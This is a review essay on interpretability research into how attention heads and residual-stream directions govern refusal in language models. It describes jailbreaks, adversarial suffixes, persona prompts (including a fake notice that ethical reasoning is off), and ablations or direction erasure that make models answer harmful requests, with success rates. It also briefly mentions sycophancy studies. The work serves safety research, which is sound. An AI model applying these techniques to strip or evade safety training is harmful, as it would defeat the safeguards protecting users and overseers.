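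To test the heads, they multiplied each selected head's output by a factor $\gamma$, where 0 removes the head and a value above 1 amplifies it. They set $\gamma$ to 0 and rescaled the output to keep its overall size stable, since generation could otherwise collapse. If this rescaling applies to the combined output of a layer's heads, it slightly amplifies the remaining heads, which could account for part of the measured effect.

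Removing 3% of the identified heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before any heads were removed, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answered 31 to 32% of the harmful requests in one of the test sets. Removing 10% more than doubled the refusal score. It isn't entirely clear what the percentages refer to. The abstract gives 3% "of these heads", but the method section uses 1%, 3% and 10% as thresholds for deciding which heads count as suppression heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% would be about 31 heads on the method section's reading and far fewer on the abstract's.

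The rise in the refusal score is weak evidence because the heads were chosen for writing against the probe's direction, so removing them should raise the probe's reading unless later layers compensate. The fall in attack success is stronger evidence because a separate safety classifier judged the replies. But broken text may also count as harmless, and Yin and colleagues limited ablation to 1% and 3% when generating replies because removing many heads may make the text incoherent. They measured the effects of ablation only by the refusal score and by attack success on harmful requests, so they could not tell whether the model had also started to refuse harmless requests.

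They also offer indirect evidence from training. For each harmful example, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning, then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest gaps, out of about 40,000. Attack success fell from 19–38% to 3–6%, compared with 1–2.5% after training on the full set. Such a large drop from so few examples fits the idea that the models already have most of what they need to refuse. However, the published comparison doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, so the size of the gap may have little to do with the drop.

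### What a direct contribution leaves out

Yin and colleagues' tracing measures only a head's direct contribution along the probe's direction. Like Huang and colleagues' ranking, it can therefore miss heads that matter because later components use their output. It can also overrate a head if later layers cancel its strongly negative contribution. Yin and colleagues list self-repair and the omission of MLPs among the limitations of their analysis.

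*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces a path from attention to the MLPs. Its method also addresses a second weakness, that Yin and colleagues' head scores are not corrected for output size. A component with a large output will write a lot along almost any direction, including the one for refusal, so some heads may rank at the extremes only because their outputs are large. The study measures how far attention and MLPs push towards words such as "Sorry" and away from words such as "Sure", then divides by the median result for 16 random vocabularies of the same size. A value near one means that the component's push is not specific to refusal.

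Even a head whose removal brings refusals back may not specifically suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B refuses many of these when they are open-ended but answers correctly when told to reply with a letter. Removing the ten heads that contribute most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of words that signal a refusal from roughly 0.007 to 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers barely changed either probability. The return of refusal was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

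Some of this rise is expected because next-token probabilities sum to one, so when the correct letter becomes less likely, the total probability of all other tokens must rise. That total grew from 0.23 to 0.35, a factor of about 1.5. If refusal words had grown in proportion, they would have reached about 0.011. The observed 0.05 is more than four times that, so redistribution alone doesn't explain it. Still, these heads mainly produce a letter. They compete with the refusal signal for the same next token, and a head can compete in this way without writing anything against refusal.

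### Switching heads off and turning them down

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report experiments on attention heads in an appendix to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Their paper is mainly about training a model to respond to a request the same way whether or not misleading text surrounds it. They suspected that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, work by drawing attention away from the harmful request and towards the text around it.

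To check this, they took 200 harmful requests and wrapped each in several known jailbreaks and in harmless framings. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without wrapping, which left 198 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 130 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 32 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The jailbreaks drew attention towards the added text, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Other statistics, including how widely each head spread its attention and how much the queries, keys and values changed, did not separate the two outcomes either.

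In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues fixed one request and one jailbreak and sampled 100 replies from each of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, linear probes could predict from the residual stream and the MLP outputs whether a reply would comply. The result was much weaker in Mistral, but its samples were unbalanced. The probes used activations from the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply. By the later positions, the model has often started writing a refusal, so a probe may be detecting what is already written rather than a decision not yet expressed in the text.

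In the third experiment, Gautam and colleagues removed heads. They first narrowed down the candidates with quick measures, such as how much the jailbreak changes the size of a head's output, then removed these candidates on a training set to find the ones that affected compliance most. Removing the selected heads clearly reduced harmful compliance on separate prompts, where the baseline rate was 74%, and behaviour on harmless instructions stayed near baseline. Testing on new prompts guards against selecting heads that looked important by luck, and the check on harmless instructions fills a gap in Yin and colleagues' ablations. This is good evidence that some heads make a jailbreak more likely to succeed.

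Gautam and colleagues also multiplied the same heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and separately shifted the heads' attention scores. These changes had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads that mattered when removed completely.

This is awkward for the idea that heads push for or against refusal in proportion to their output. In the first section's three-head example, head C contributes −2 and the other two contribute 4 in total. If $\alpha$ is the factor applied to C, the refusal total is

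$$T(\alpha) = 4 - 2\alpha$$

Halving C should therefore raise the total by half as much as removing it, and doubling C should lower the total to 0. The model either complies or refuses, so halving C may not change its response to any single prompt. Across many prompts with different starting totals, however, halving C should make the model refuse some prompts it had complied with, and doubling C should make it comply with some it had refused.

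One possible explanation is that only complete removal disrupts later layers in the way Olsson and colleagues warn about. But general disruption should also affect harmless replies, and those hardly changed. A later component may instead act whenever the head's signal exceeds some level. Half the signal could still be enough, which would explain why only complete removal has a large effect. Neither explanation accounts for the inconsistency across settings. Gautam and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for a more distributed mechanism and call the ablation a coarse edit.

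Yin and colleagues' ablation formula also allows intermediate values of $\gamma$, but they report results only for heads set to zero. Whether refusal suppression heads act in proportion to their output therefore remains untested.

### Heads that change under attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) finds that attacks produce compliance mainly by weakening heads that support refusal, more than by strengthening heads that oppose it. The paper compares how heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat respond to harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refuses, and the same harmful requests inside a successful jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks were rare, and about 10,000 attempts produced 176 usable pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

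For each head they measured the contribution to a refusal direction, then compared the distributions of this value for two kinds of prompt with the overlap coefficient:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers first kept the heads whose distributions for harmful and harmless requests had an overlap below 0.5. Most of these heads responded to a harmful request in much the same way with or without the jailbreak. In Llama-3, 38 of them changed substantially, with the contribution to refusal falling in 21 and rising in 17. In Llama-2, it fell in 20 and rose in 19. The heads whose contribution fell were mostly in early layers, and those whose contribution rose were mostly in middle layers.

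The size of these groups depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama-3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 heads that fall and 8 that rise, while 0.6 gives 45 and 51. At 0.9 there are 207 of each. We would also expect an even split if the long text added by a jailbreak simply moved heads in arbitrary directions, so the classification alone is weak evidence that the two groups have different functions.

Yin, Han and Li's intervention is stronger evidence. They pushed the outputs of the falling heads against refusal on harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 84% in Llama-2. The same push on randomly chosen heads gave 4% and 10%. Because the push adds an opposing signal instead of removing the heads' own, it establishes that refusal is sensitive to disturbance at these heads, but not how much refusal normally depends on their outputs.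 Yin, Han and Li don't claim that real attacks work only in this way.

Removing the rising heads during a jailbreak reduced the average activity of heads in the middle and later layers by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. This average uses absolute values, so it mixes contributions for and against refusal, and it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed.

Yin, Han and Li also worked out which words caused the changes. The words of the harmful request affected both groups similarly, but the words of the jailbreak lowered one group's contribution and raised the other's, by about 1.5 standard deviations each. Some heads then contributed less to refusal than they do on harmless requests. The same head can therefore support refusal when a harmful request is made plainly, but stop supporting it, or even oppose it, when a jailbreak surrounds the request. A label such as "refusal suppression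 head" may then describe a head's behaviour on one kind of prompt rather than a fixed role.

Some information about harm remains in the model's activations even when the attack works. A detector using activations from a broad set of components in Llama-3-8B identified harmful inputs with an average F1 score of 0.888, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.797 when the model's own refusals served as the detector. In Gemma-2B, the scores were 0.853 and 0.470. Like the high probe scores during the reasoning in Yin and colleagues' models, these results are consistent with a competition that the refusal side loses. They are equally consistent with a model that detects harm in one part of the network but doesn't pass enough of that information to the parts that produce a refusal.

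## The view that opposed heads compete, from ethical choices under role-play

The refusal studies sorted heads mainly by what they write along a refusal direction, whereas Singh sorted them by how removing them changes a model's ethical choices when it plays a character. Singh had first trained the model to resist unethical characters, then removed heads to find out why it still failed to resist one kind of them.

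### Training on a game and testing on stories

The training method builds on *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In the main experiments, the opponent copied the model's previous move. In one version of the training, the model lost 3 points whenever it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. It soon stopped doing this almost entirely, and it nearly always followed the same rule in four other games with different payoffs.

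Tennant and colleagues rewarded only what the model did. Singh also tried rewarding the reasons it gave. The idea comes from *MoralReason* (2025), a study that used reinforcement learning to teach models to apply a chosen moral framework to unfamiliar situations. In Singh's version, Gemma-2-27B gives its reasoning as it plays, and a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores that reasoning from 0 to 4. The judge looks at whether the reasoning follows duty-based ethics, how good it is and whether it supports the action, and takes points off for what Singh calls gamification. The total reward is

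$$R = R_{\text{env}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the model's payoff in the game. Singh did not check the judge's scores against human moral judgements, so a high reward means only that Claude approved of the reasoning.

The tests use stories modelled on a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Each of Singh's stories involves a single decision, on themes such as scarce resources, divided loyalties, corruption and whistleblowing. One research group rated all the options and did not measure how far its raters agreed. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but comparisons between versions of the model on the same stories are less affected.

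Singh put five kinds of persona prompt in front of these stories. One tells the model to value practical results over principles, and one claims the authority of a famous expert. Another assigns it a ruthless character from a television drama. The fourth imitates a system notice that ethical reasoning is switched off, and the last argues that the choice that looks immoral is really the moral one. All of them go into the system message, where an attacker has the most influence. If $S_a$ is the average ethical score under persona $a$ (lower is more ethical), the mean worsening is

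$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5} S_a - S_{\text{no persona}}$$

A model that ignored every persona would have a mean worsening of zero.

### What the training changed

The main results come from 205 stories and five random seeds. In every version below except the first and third, a quarter of the training episodes began with a persona prompt. These prompts included an unnamed fictional character but never a named one.

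| Version of Gemma-2-27B | No persona | First named character | Second named character | Unnamed character | Mean worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.322 | 0.298 | +0.175 |
| Random reward, with personas | 0.062 | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.297 | +0.168 |
| Random reward, without personas | 0.058 | 0.285 | 0.320 | 0.307 | +0.177 |
| Reward for moral actions | 0.041 | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.047 | +0.045 |
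| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.048 | +0.030 |

(The mean worsening counts only the first named character, along with the four personas that aren't fictional.)

Training with the judge's score cut the mean worsening from 0.175 to 0.030. Replacing that score with a random number between 0 and 4 removed nearly all the benefit, even though training included the same kinds of persona. Personas also don't seem to be necessary for the benefit. In a smaller test on 30 stories, a version trained on moral reasoning without personas worsened by 0.031, compared with 0.162 for the untrained model.

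The random reward is a good control for exposure to personas and for the training process itself, but it can't show that the reward had to be about morality. A judge that consistently favoured some other quality, such as careful argument, might also have helped, and Singh acknowledges that this control is missing. It is also puzzling that the version of Gemma-2-27B rewarded for moral actions became almost as robust as the one rewarded for reasoning. The model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so there was little for the action reward to correct, and it applied to only 10 of 3,040 training responses. Singh suggests that rare rewards may be enough if they always push in the same direction, but what the model learned from them remains unclear.

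The scores vary little between seeds. For the version trained on moral reasoning, the mean worsening has a standard deviation of 0.002. Singh describes the seeds as separate training runs, but the untrained model also has five seeds, and its variation can come only from randomness in the evaluation.

The trained model still has trouble with named characters. Its score was 0.167 under the first named character, but under each of the other four personas it was within 0.01 of its score with no persona. The first named character accounts for about four fifths of the worsening that remains after training, compared with a quarter of the worsening in the untrained model.

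The version trained without any personas shows the same gap between named and unnamed characters, with scores of 0.125 and 0.175 for the two named characters and 0.045 for the unnamed one. This counts against the explanation that the gap arises because the model was trained with an unnamed character but never a named one. Singh suggests that a name gives the model a stronger identity to hold on to. The problem is worse in a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, where the score under the first named character was 0.246 before moral training and 0.288 after it. Adding a safety instruction before the persona also had little effect, lowering the score by 1 to 14% in the various versions of the 27B model.

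The training also lowered accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of yes-or-no moral judgements, by about 11 points from 78%. The replies were still readable, so the model had changed its answers and not just their format. It may have become too quick to call things wrong, but the overall accuracy isn't enough to confirm this. Either way, the training didn't make the model better at ethics in general, and "alignment" in the head experiment means scoring well on the stories.

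### Removing 160 heads one at a time

Singh ran the head ablation on the version trained on moral reasoning with personas, using the first named character and 30 stories. The intact model scored 0.189, where a higher score means less ethical choices. Singh then zeroed each of the 32 heads in layers 12, 18, 21, 24 and 36 in turn and recorded the new score. A head counts as an alignment head if removing it raises the score by more than 0.02, and as a compliance head if removing it lowers the score by more than 0.02.

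| Effect of removing the head | Singh's name | Number of heads | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above +0.02 | Alignment head | 25 | +0.063 |
| Below −0.02 | Compliance head | 38 | −0.069 |
| Between −0.01 and +0.01 | Neutral | 54 | |
| Between 0.01 and 0.02 in either direction | None | 43 | |

The score is an average over 30 stories, so an effect of 0.02 is a total change of 0.6. One changed choice can produce that if the old and new options have very different ratings. The largest effect, −0.069, is a total change of about 2.1, which takes at least three changed choices because no option can score above 1. That is still large for one head. If the trained model scores about 0.045 on these stories without a persona, as it does on the full set, removing this head undoes roughly half of the persona's effect.

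The number of heads over the threshold is also strikingly large, at 63 of 160, or 39%, and it would be 106 with a threshold of 0.01. When Zhou and colleagues removed each head in Llama-2-7b-chat singly, they found that most made almost no difference to refusal. An average of ratings can register small shifts that a refusal rate would miss, so some increase is to be expected. But if the effects are real and not chance variation, ethical choices in character depend on far more heads than the view that safety depends on a few heads would suggest.

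The removals in Gemma 2 are also less clean than the sum of head outputs in the first section implies. As the Gemma Team (2024) explains in *Gemma 2*, the model normalises the output of each attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $g$ is a learned scale for each entry, the layer adds

$$y = g \odot \frac{\sum_h o_h}{\text{rms}\left(\sum_h o_h\right)}$$

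where rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries. Zeroing head $k$ removes its term from the numerator but also changes the denominator, which multiplies the contribution of every other head in the layer by

$$\frac{\text{rms}\left(\sum_h o_h\right)}{\text{rms}\left(\sum_{h \neq k} o_h\right)}$$

If removing a head makes the sum 5% smaller, the other 31 heads each contribute about 5% more. So when Singh removes a compliance head, any alignment heads in the same layer may also contribute more, and the measured effect combines both changes. If the removed head mostly opposed the others, the sum gets larger and the others contribute less.

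### Singh's reading and the evidence for it

Singh concludes that ethical behaviour under a persona is a balance between two competing circuits. In this account, compliance heads push the model to act as the character would, and they sit in the early to middle layers, with the strongest mainly in layers 12 and 21. Alignment heads occur in all the tested layers, and the strongest is in layer 36. The model would therefore first take in the persona and then apply the resistance it learned in training. The average effect in each layer is close to zero or slightly negative, which Singh interprets as the two groups roughly cancelling out.

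Singh uses this view to explain why personas can succeed despite moral training, because compliance heads outnumber alignment heads and have a slightly larger maximum effect. The view is also meant to explain why fiction is so hard to resist, because role-play may activate the compliance heads more strongly, and why steering along one direction works poorly against fiction.

The results fit the idea of opposition in one respect. Singh recorded the direction of every effect, and removing heads had effects in both directions in the same model under the same prompt. If the persona worked only by weakening heads that support ethical choices, there would be no reason for 38 removals to improve those choices. The unsigned rankings of safety heads could not show this because they leave out the direction of each effect.

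The evidence that compliance heads tend to come before alignment heads is much weaker. Two of the five strongest alignment heads are in layer 12, before resistance is supposed to start, and the third-strongest compliance head is in layer 24, so the strongest heads of both kinds occur in overlapping layers. Singh doesn't report how many heads of each kind are in each layer, which would be a better test of the order.

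A further difficulty is that the experiment covered only five of 46 layers, or about 11% of the model's 1,472 heads. Singh used the same five layers in the steering tests, which centre on layer 21, and they aren't a representative sample of the network. They include none of the layers before layer 12, although training seems to have changed those earlier layers most. Singh compared the activations of the trained and untrained versions using linear CKA, a measure that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average across layers was 0.82, but the first layer scored only 0.09.

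Work on another task also points to the earliest layers. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) gave models a role, asked them to judge how relevant documents were to a query, and swapped activations between runs to find the heads that mattered. Swaps on the words describing the role had only small effects, mostly before layer 13. The tasks have little else in common, but if Gemma-2-27B handles personas in a similar way, the ethical-choice experiment began at layers where much of that processing was already over.

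The counts also don't determine which side wins, because heads contribute different amounts. In the three-head example, one head contributing +3 outweighs one contributing −2, and replacing the −2 head with two heads contributing −1 each would not change the total. Since Singh counted heads only under a named character, the counts of 38 and 25 can't explain why the trained model resists the other four personas. Compliance heads may also outnumber alignment heads under those personas. The claim that fiction engages compliance heads more is a conjecture until someone repeats the removals under the other personas and compares the effects.

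Two further comparisons would help to interpret the labels. The first is to remove the same heads from the untrained model. Singh describes the later alignment heads as applying learned resistance, but they may have done the same thing before the training. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for refusal, since their chat model still refused after they restored the base model's attention parameters. The second is to remove the heads when there is no persona. If the score still rises, the heads support sensible choices in general, and calling them a defence against personas would be misleading. Damage alone could also raise the score, because a model that picks options at random would score the average of the four ratings, which may well be worse than 0.189.

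### Staying in character

A compliance head might only help the model stay in character and have nothing to do with ethics. The character in Singh's experiment is unscrupulous, so removing such a head would make the model play the part less faithfully and choose more ethically. If the character were highly ethical, removing the same head could make the model's choices less ethical.

Heads of this kind seem to exist in other models. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some were harmful, such as a malicious persona, and others were stylistic, such as a humorous or passionate one. For each persona, they computed a difference-in-means direction for the whole attention layer by comparing prompts that call for the persona with neutral ones, then measured how much each head contributed to that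 direction. In each model, the same three heads, all in one layer, ranked highest for all six personas.

They zeroed these heads in Qwen one after another, along with high-ranking heads from two other layers, while the prompt called for a persona. The replies then expressed the persona much less strongly, as rated by a judge model. Removing random heads had no such effect, and the replies remained coherent. This is stronger evidence than removing single heads would provide, because the test covers a growing group of heads and includes a random comparison. However, the judge did not rate the ethics of a decision.

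Izawa and colleagues also found heads that write against the persona direction, and suspected that these keep the text coherent by limiting excessive style. If so, heads can have opposing effects on a persona without either side representing morality. The concentration in one layer may be particular to those two models, since several layers contained such heads in the larger gemma-3-12b-it, which is closer to the model Singh used. So even if the compliance heads in Gemma-2-27B were spread across many layers, they could still be heads for playing a character. Running Singh's experiment with a kind character, or measuring how far the replies stay in character, could distinguish the two possibilities.

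### Removing heads together

Singh removed heads only one at a time, and the published effects can't all be added together. The three largest compliance effects total −0.203, which would take the intact score of 0.189 below zero, and no score can be that low. Adding the effects of all 38 compliance heads, each more than 0.02, would lower it by more than 0.76. If the effects are stable, the heads must therefore overlap in what they do. For example, several may be steps in a single process, so that removing one breaks it and removing a second changes little. There would then be fewer than 38 separate sources of compliance.

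*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found something similar in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers tested 96 heads in six layers, singly and in combination. The six most important heads had far less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The study attributes this to heads compensating for one another. But heads that compensate for one another would normally have little effect alone and a large effect together, so it seems at least as likely that these heads carry out steps in a shared process.

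The same researchers also compared the heads across three forms of sycophancy, and testing Singh's conjecture about fiction would require the same kind of comparison. Of the 96 heads, 26 were selective for one form, meaning that removing any one of them disrupted that form noticeably more than the other two. No head was selective for either of the other forms, and in one layer the two heads with the most influence affected all three about equally. Compliance heads could likewise serve every persona, in which case they would not explain what is special about fiction.

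*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) shows how to test a claim about two opposed groups of heads, in this case those involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers assigned each head a role by intervening on that head alone. They then kept the roles fixed and removed one group, then the other, then both together, on 500 prompts they had not used to assign the roles. Singh, by contrast, used the same 30 stories to label the heads and to measure their effects. If the two-group reading is right, then on new stories, removing all the compliance heads should improve the model's choices and removing all the alignment heads should make them worse. If removing both leaves the score roughly unchanged, that would be good evidence that the groups balance each other.

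Singh suggests that amplifying the alignment heads while suppressing the compliance heads could make the model more robust than moral training does, particularly against fictional characters. This proposal relies on the same untested assumption, and Singh didn't try it. Amplification looks doubtful because, in Gautam and colleagues' experiments with jailbreaks, changing the strength of heads had weak and inconsistent effects even when removing them completely had worked. Suppression has better support, since removing single heads did lower the score, but its side effects are unknown. If the compliance heads are in fact heads for staying in character, suppressing them would also make the model worse at playing harmless characters.

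## The view that a direction carries refusal and heads feed it

A third view is that a model refuses when its residual stream lies far enough along a certain direction, and that many heads and MLPs can move it there. If so, a head matters only through how far it moves the residual stream along that direction, and different searches could easily return different heads. People who hold this view have therefore given up on finding the particular heads behind refusal. The main evidence comes from researchers who began by looking for such heads and changed their minds.

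### Six heads in Llama-2

Arditi and Obeso (2023) did roughly the reverse of an ablation in *Refusal mechanisms*. They recorded Llama-2-7b-chat's activations on harmful prompts and copied some of them into runs on harmless prompts, to see which ones would make the model refuse. Half of the 32 prompts asked how to make a dangerous object, and the other half asked how to make something harmless, such as a pie. The refusal score was the model's raw score for "Sorry" minus its raw score for "Sure".

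Copying the residual stream at a single token of the chat template, just after the request, was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. Most of the signal at that token came from attention heads in fairly early layers, and six heads stood out. Copying only their outputs produced a weak warning about illegal ingredients, and doubling those outputs produced a clear refusal. The model also declined to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying that creating a living being requires careful consideration. The refusals still concerned the object the user had asked about, so Arditi and Obeso concluded that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately.

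For each of the six heads, they then subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. The six resulting directions were similar, so they averaged them into one. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the model refuse a request about smoothies, and subtracting it made the model answer a harmful request.

A reader asked whether switching the heads off would also stop refusals. Arditi and Obeso replied that they had tried both ablating the six heads and replacing their outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and that the model still refused strongly each time. The heads were therefore not necessary for refusal, although they were sufficient to cause it.

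Subtracting the heads' shared direction worked although removing the heads did not, which could be because other components write along the same direction. Suppose the six heads add 3 to a refusal total and other components add another 3. Without the heads, the total is still 3 and the model refuses. Subtracting a vector can remove more than the heads added, and Arditi and Obeso subtracted theirs at several layers, which could take away the whole 6 or more. But the subtraction may also have pushed the residual stream further than removing any set of heads would.

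### Computing the direction and erasing it

The search for heads continued with a larger group, which used several patching methods to look for a refusal circuit. The group's preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), reports that they found the rough outlines of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it. They suggest a reason in hindsight. Models learn to refuse only in the last stage of training, which seems to adjust existing circuits more than it builds new ones. (Zhou and colleagues' hybrid model, which still refused with the base model's attention parameters, points the same way.)

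The group then hypothesised that refusal has a bottleneck, where many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream and this feature triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both predictions on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means direction $r$ at every layer and every template token after the request, by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. They then used separate requests to choose one direction per model that worked in both tests and changed the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

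To erase the direction, they scale $r$ to length one, written $\hat r$, and change every residual stream vector $x$ to

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{T} x)$$

The product $\hat r^{T}x$ is a number that measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. Multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives the part of $x$ that lies along the direction, and the subtraction removes only that part. In two dimensions, with $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, which immediately removes whatever any component writes along $\hat r$. Erasing a direction therefore removes one dimension, out of thousands, from what all the components write, whereas ablating a head removes everything that one component writes.

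The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction erased, they refused far less often and wrote replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe. To test the opposite, Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at the layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

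In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran a similar two-way test on three newer models. On harmful requests, they subtracted the direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues had erased it.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, intact | Harmful, direction subtracted | Harmless requests answered, intact | Harmless, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 80% | 99% | 0% |
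| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 85% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 83% | 99.5% | 1.5% |

Erasing the direction reduces refusal and adding it induces refusal, and these effects are larger than almost any in the head experiments. The two tests also guard against different mistakes, because erasing a direction that merely accompanies refusal could leave refusal unchanged, and adding a vector that merely damages the model would be unlikely to produce fluent refusals about yoga.

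It is less certain what the direction represents. The preview post makes no claim about this and allows that it could be harm, danger or something with no simple meaning. The method can't settle the question because the models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it. The post also reports that the main pattern of variation in Gemma 7B's activations separates harmful from harmless requests in the middle and later layers, and calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but this separation mixes harmfulness with refusal in the same way. The two-way test also doesn't explain how a model gets from the words of a request to a position along the direction, and attention heads are relevant to that step.

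### What removing a head does to the direction

The residual stream is a sum, so its position along $\hat r$ is also a sum, with one term $\hat r^{T} o_c$ for the output $o_c$ of each head or MLP (plus a term for the token's initial vector). If an experimenter removes head $h$, later components receive a different input and write $o'_c$ where they would have written $o_c$. The position along the direction then changes by

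$$\Delta p = -\,\hat r^{T} o_h \;+ \sum_{c \text{ after } h} \hat r^{T}\,(o'_c - o_c)$$

The first term is the negative of the head's direct contribution. The second is the change in what later components write because they no longer receive the head's output. If a head contributes 2 directly but later components write 1.5 more when it is removed, the position falls by only 0.5. This compensation is called self-repair. Removing a head that writes nothing along the direction can still lower the position by 3 if later heads used its output to find the harmful words.

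Arditi and colleagues used the first term to study how an attack works. For Qwen 1.8B, they found one adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters that gets the model to answer the request before it. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. With random text, the final token's activation still lay strongly along the refusal direction, but with the suffix it looked much like the activation for a harmless request.

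They also picked the eight heads with the largest direct contributions on harmful requests. With the suffix in place, these heads wrote much less along the direction, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. This fits a simple account in which the heads copy a harm signal from the request to the final token, and the suffix draws their attention away from the request. But the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, and the study didn't test whether forcing the heads to attend to the request again would restore refusal. The jailbreaks that Gautam and colleagues tested shifted attention about equally whether or not they worked, so such a shift may not be enough to prevent refusal.

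*First Token Matters* goes from heads to a direction by way of ablation. It removes 200 safety heads at once from an instruction-tuned model and records how the residual stream changes on harmful requests. Let $\delta_l$ be the activation at layer $l$ without the heads minus the activation with them, averaged over the tokens of a request. Changes build up from layer to layer, so the method subtracts the previous layer's change to isolate what happens at each layer:

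$$u_l = \delta_l - \delta_{l-1}$$

The refusal vector $v_l$ for the layer is the direction most opposed to these changes across all the requests. If $v_l$ has length one, it is the average of the $u_l$, negated and rescaled. The method is therefore another difference in means, this time between the model with and without its safety heads, much as Singh's direction compares a model with and without moral training. It also captures both terms of $\Delta p$, since $\delta_l$ includes whatever later heads and MLPs do differently.

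The researchers then steered along these vectors in two reasoning models from the same families as the instruction-tuned ones. In the 8B model, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 45% to 21% with steering towards refusal and rose to 75% with steering away from it. In the 7B model, it fell from 59% to 27% and rose to 87%, respectively. The heads' joint effect therefore seems to lie along directions that control refusal, even in related models.

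Two hundred heads is about a fifth of all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, however, and the steering results include no comparison with vectors obtained by removing 200 random heads, so it's hard to say how much the choice of heads mattered. In the same study, adding the refusal vectors only at the first token of the reasoning cut harmful answers on a second test set from 49% to 15% in the 7B model and from 37% to 7% in the 8B model. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut them to 20% and 4%. These results suggest some caution about what steering reveals, because something added at the start of a text can change what follows without being part of what normally determines the model's response.

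### Which parts of attention a steering vector uses

Cheng and colleagues asked how an added refusal vector produces its effect. It could change where heads attend or what they copy.

The second route has a simple form. In the notation of the first section, and leaving out normalisation, a head's output for token $i$ after steering by $\alpha s$ at every token is

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V (x_j + \alpha s) = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j \;+\; \alpha\, W_O W_V s$$

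The last term comes out of the sum because the attention weights add up to one, and it doesn't depend on the prompt or on where the head attends. Cheng and colleagues call $W_O W_V s$ the head's steering value vector. In the full version, they first multiply $s$ by the normalisation step's learned scales. Normalisation makes the size of the term vary with the prompt, but its direction stays the same.

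To compare the routes, they blocked each in turn and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared. To block the attention patterns, they ran the model with and without steering for each new token and copied the attention weights from the unsteered run into the steered one. They did the same for the values. In one further test they removed only the steering value vectors, and in another only the part of the steering vector that reaches the MLPs directly.

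| What they blocked | Average loss of effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention patterns | 8.8 |
| Changes in values | 64.0 |
| Steering value vectors only | 47.0 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 |

The averages cover three models and both tests, steering towards refusal and steering away from it. The published rates imply that steering with nothing blocked changed behaviour by about 89 points, so fixing the attention patterns removed roughly a tenth of the effect and fixing the values removed most of it. The losses add up to more than the whole effect, so the routes through the values and the MLPs depend on each other.

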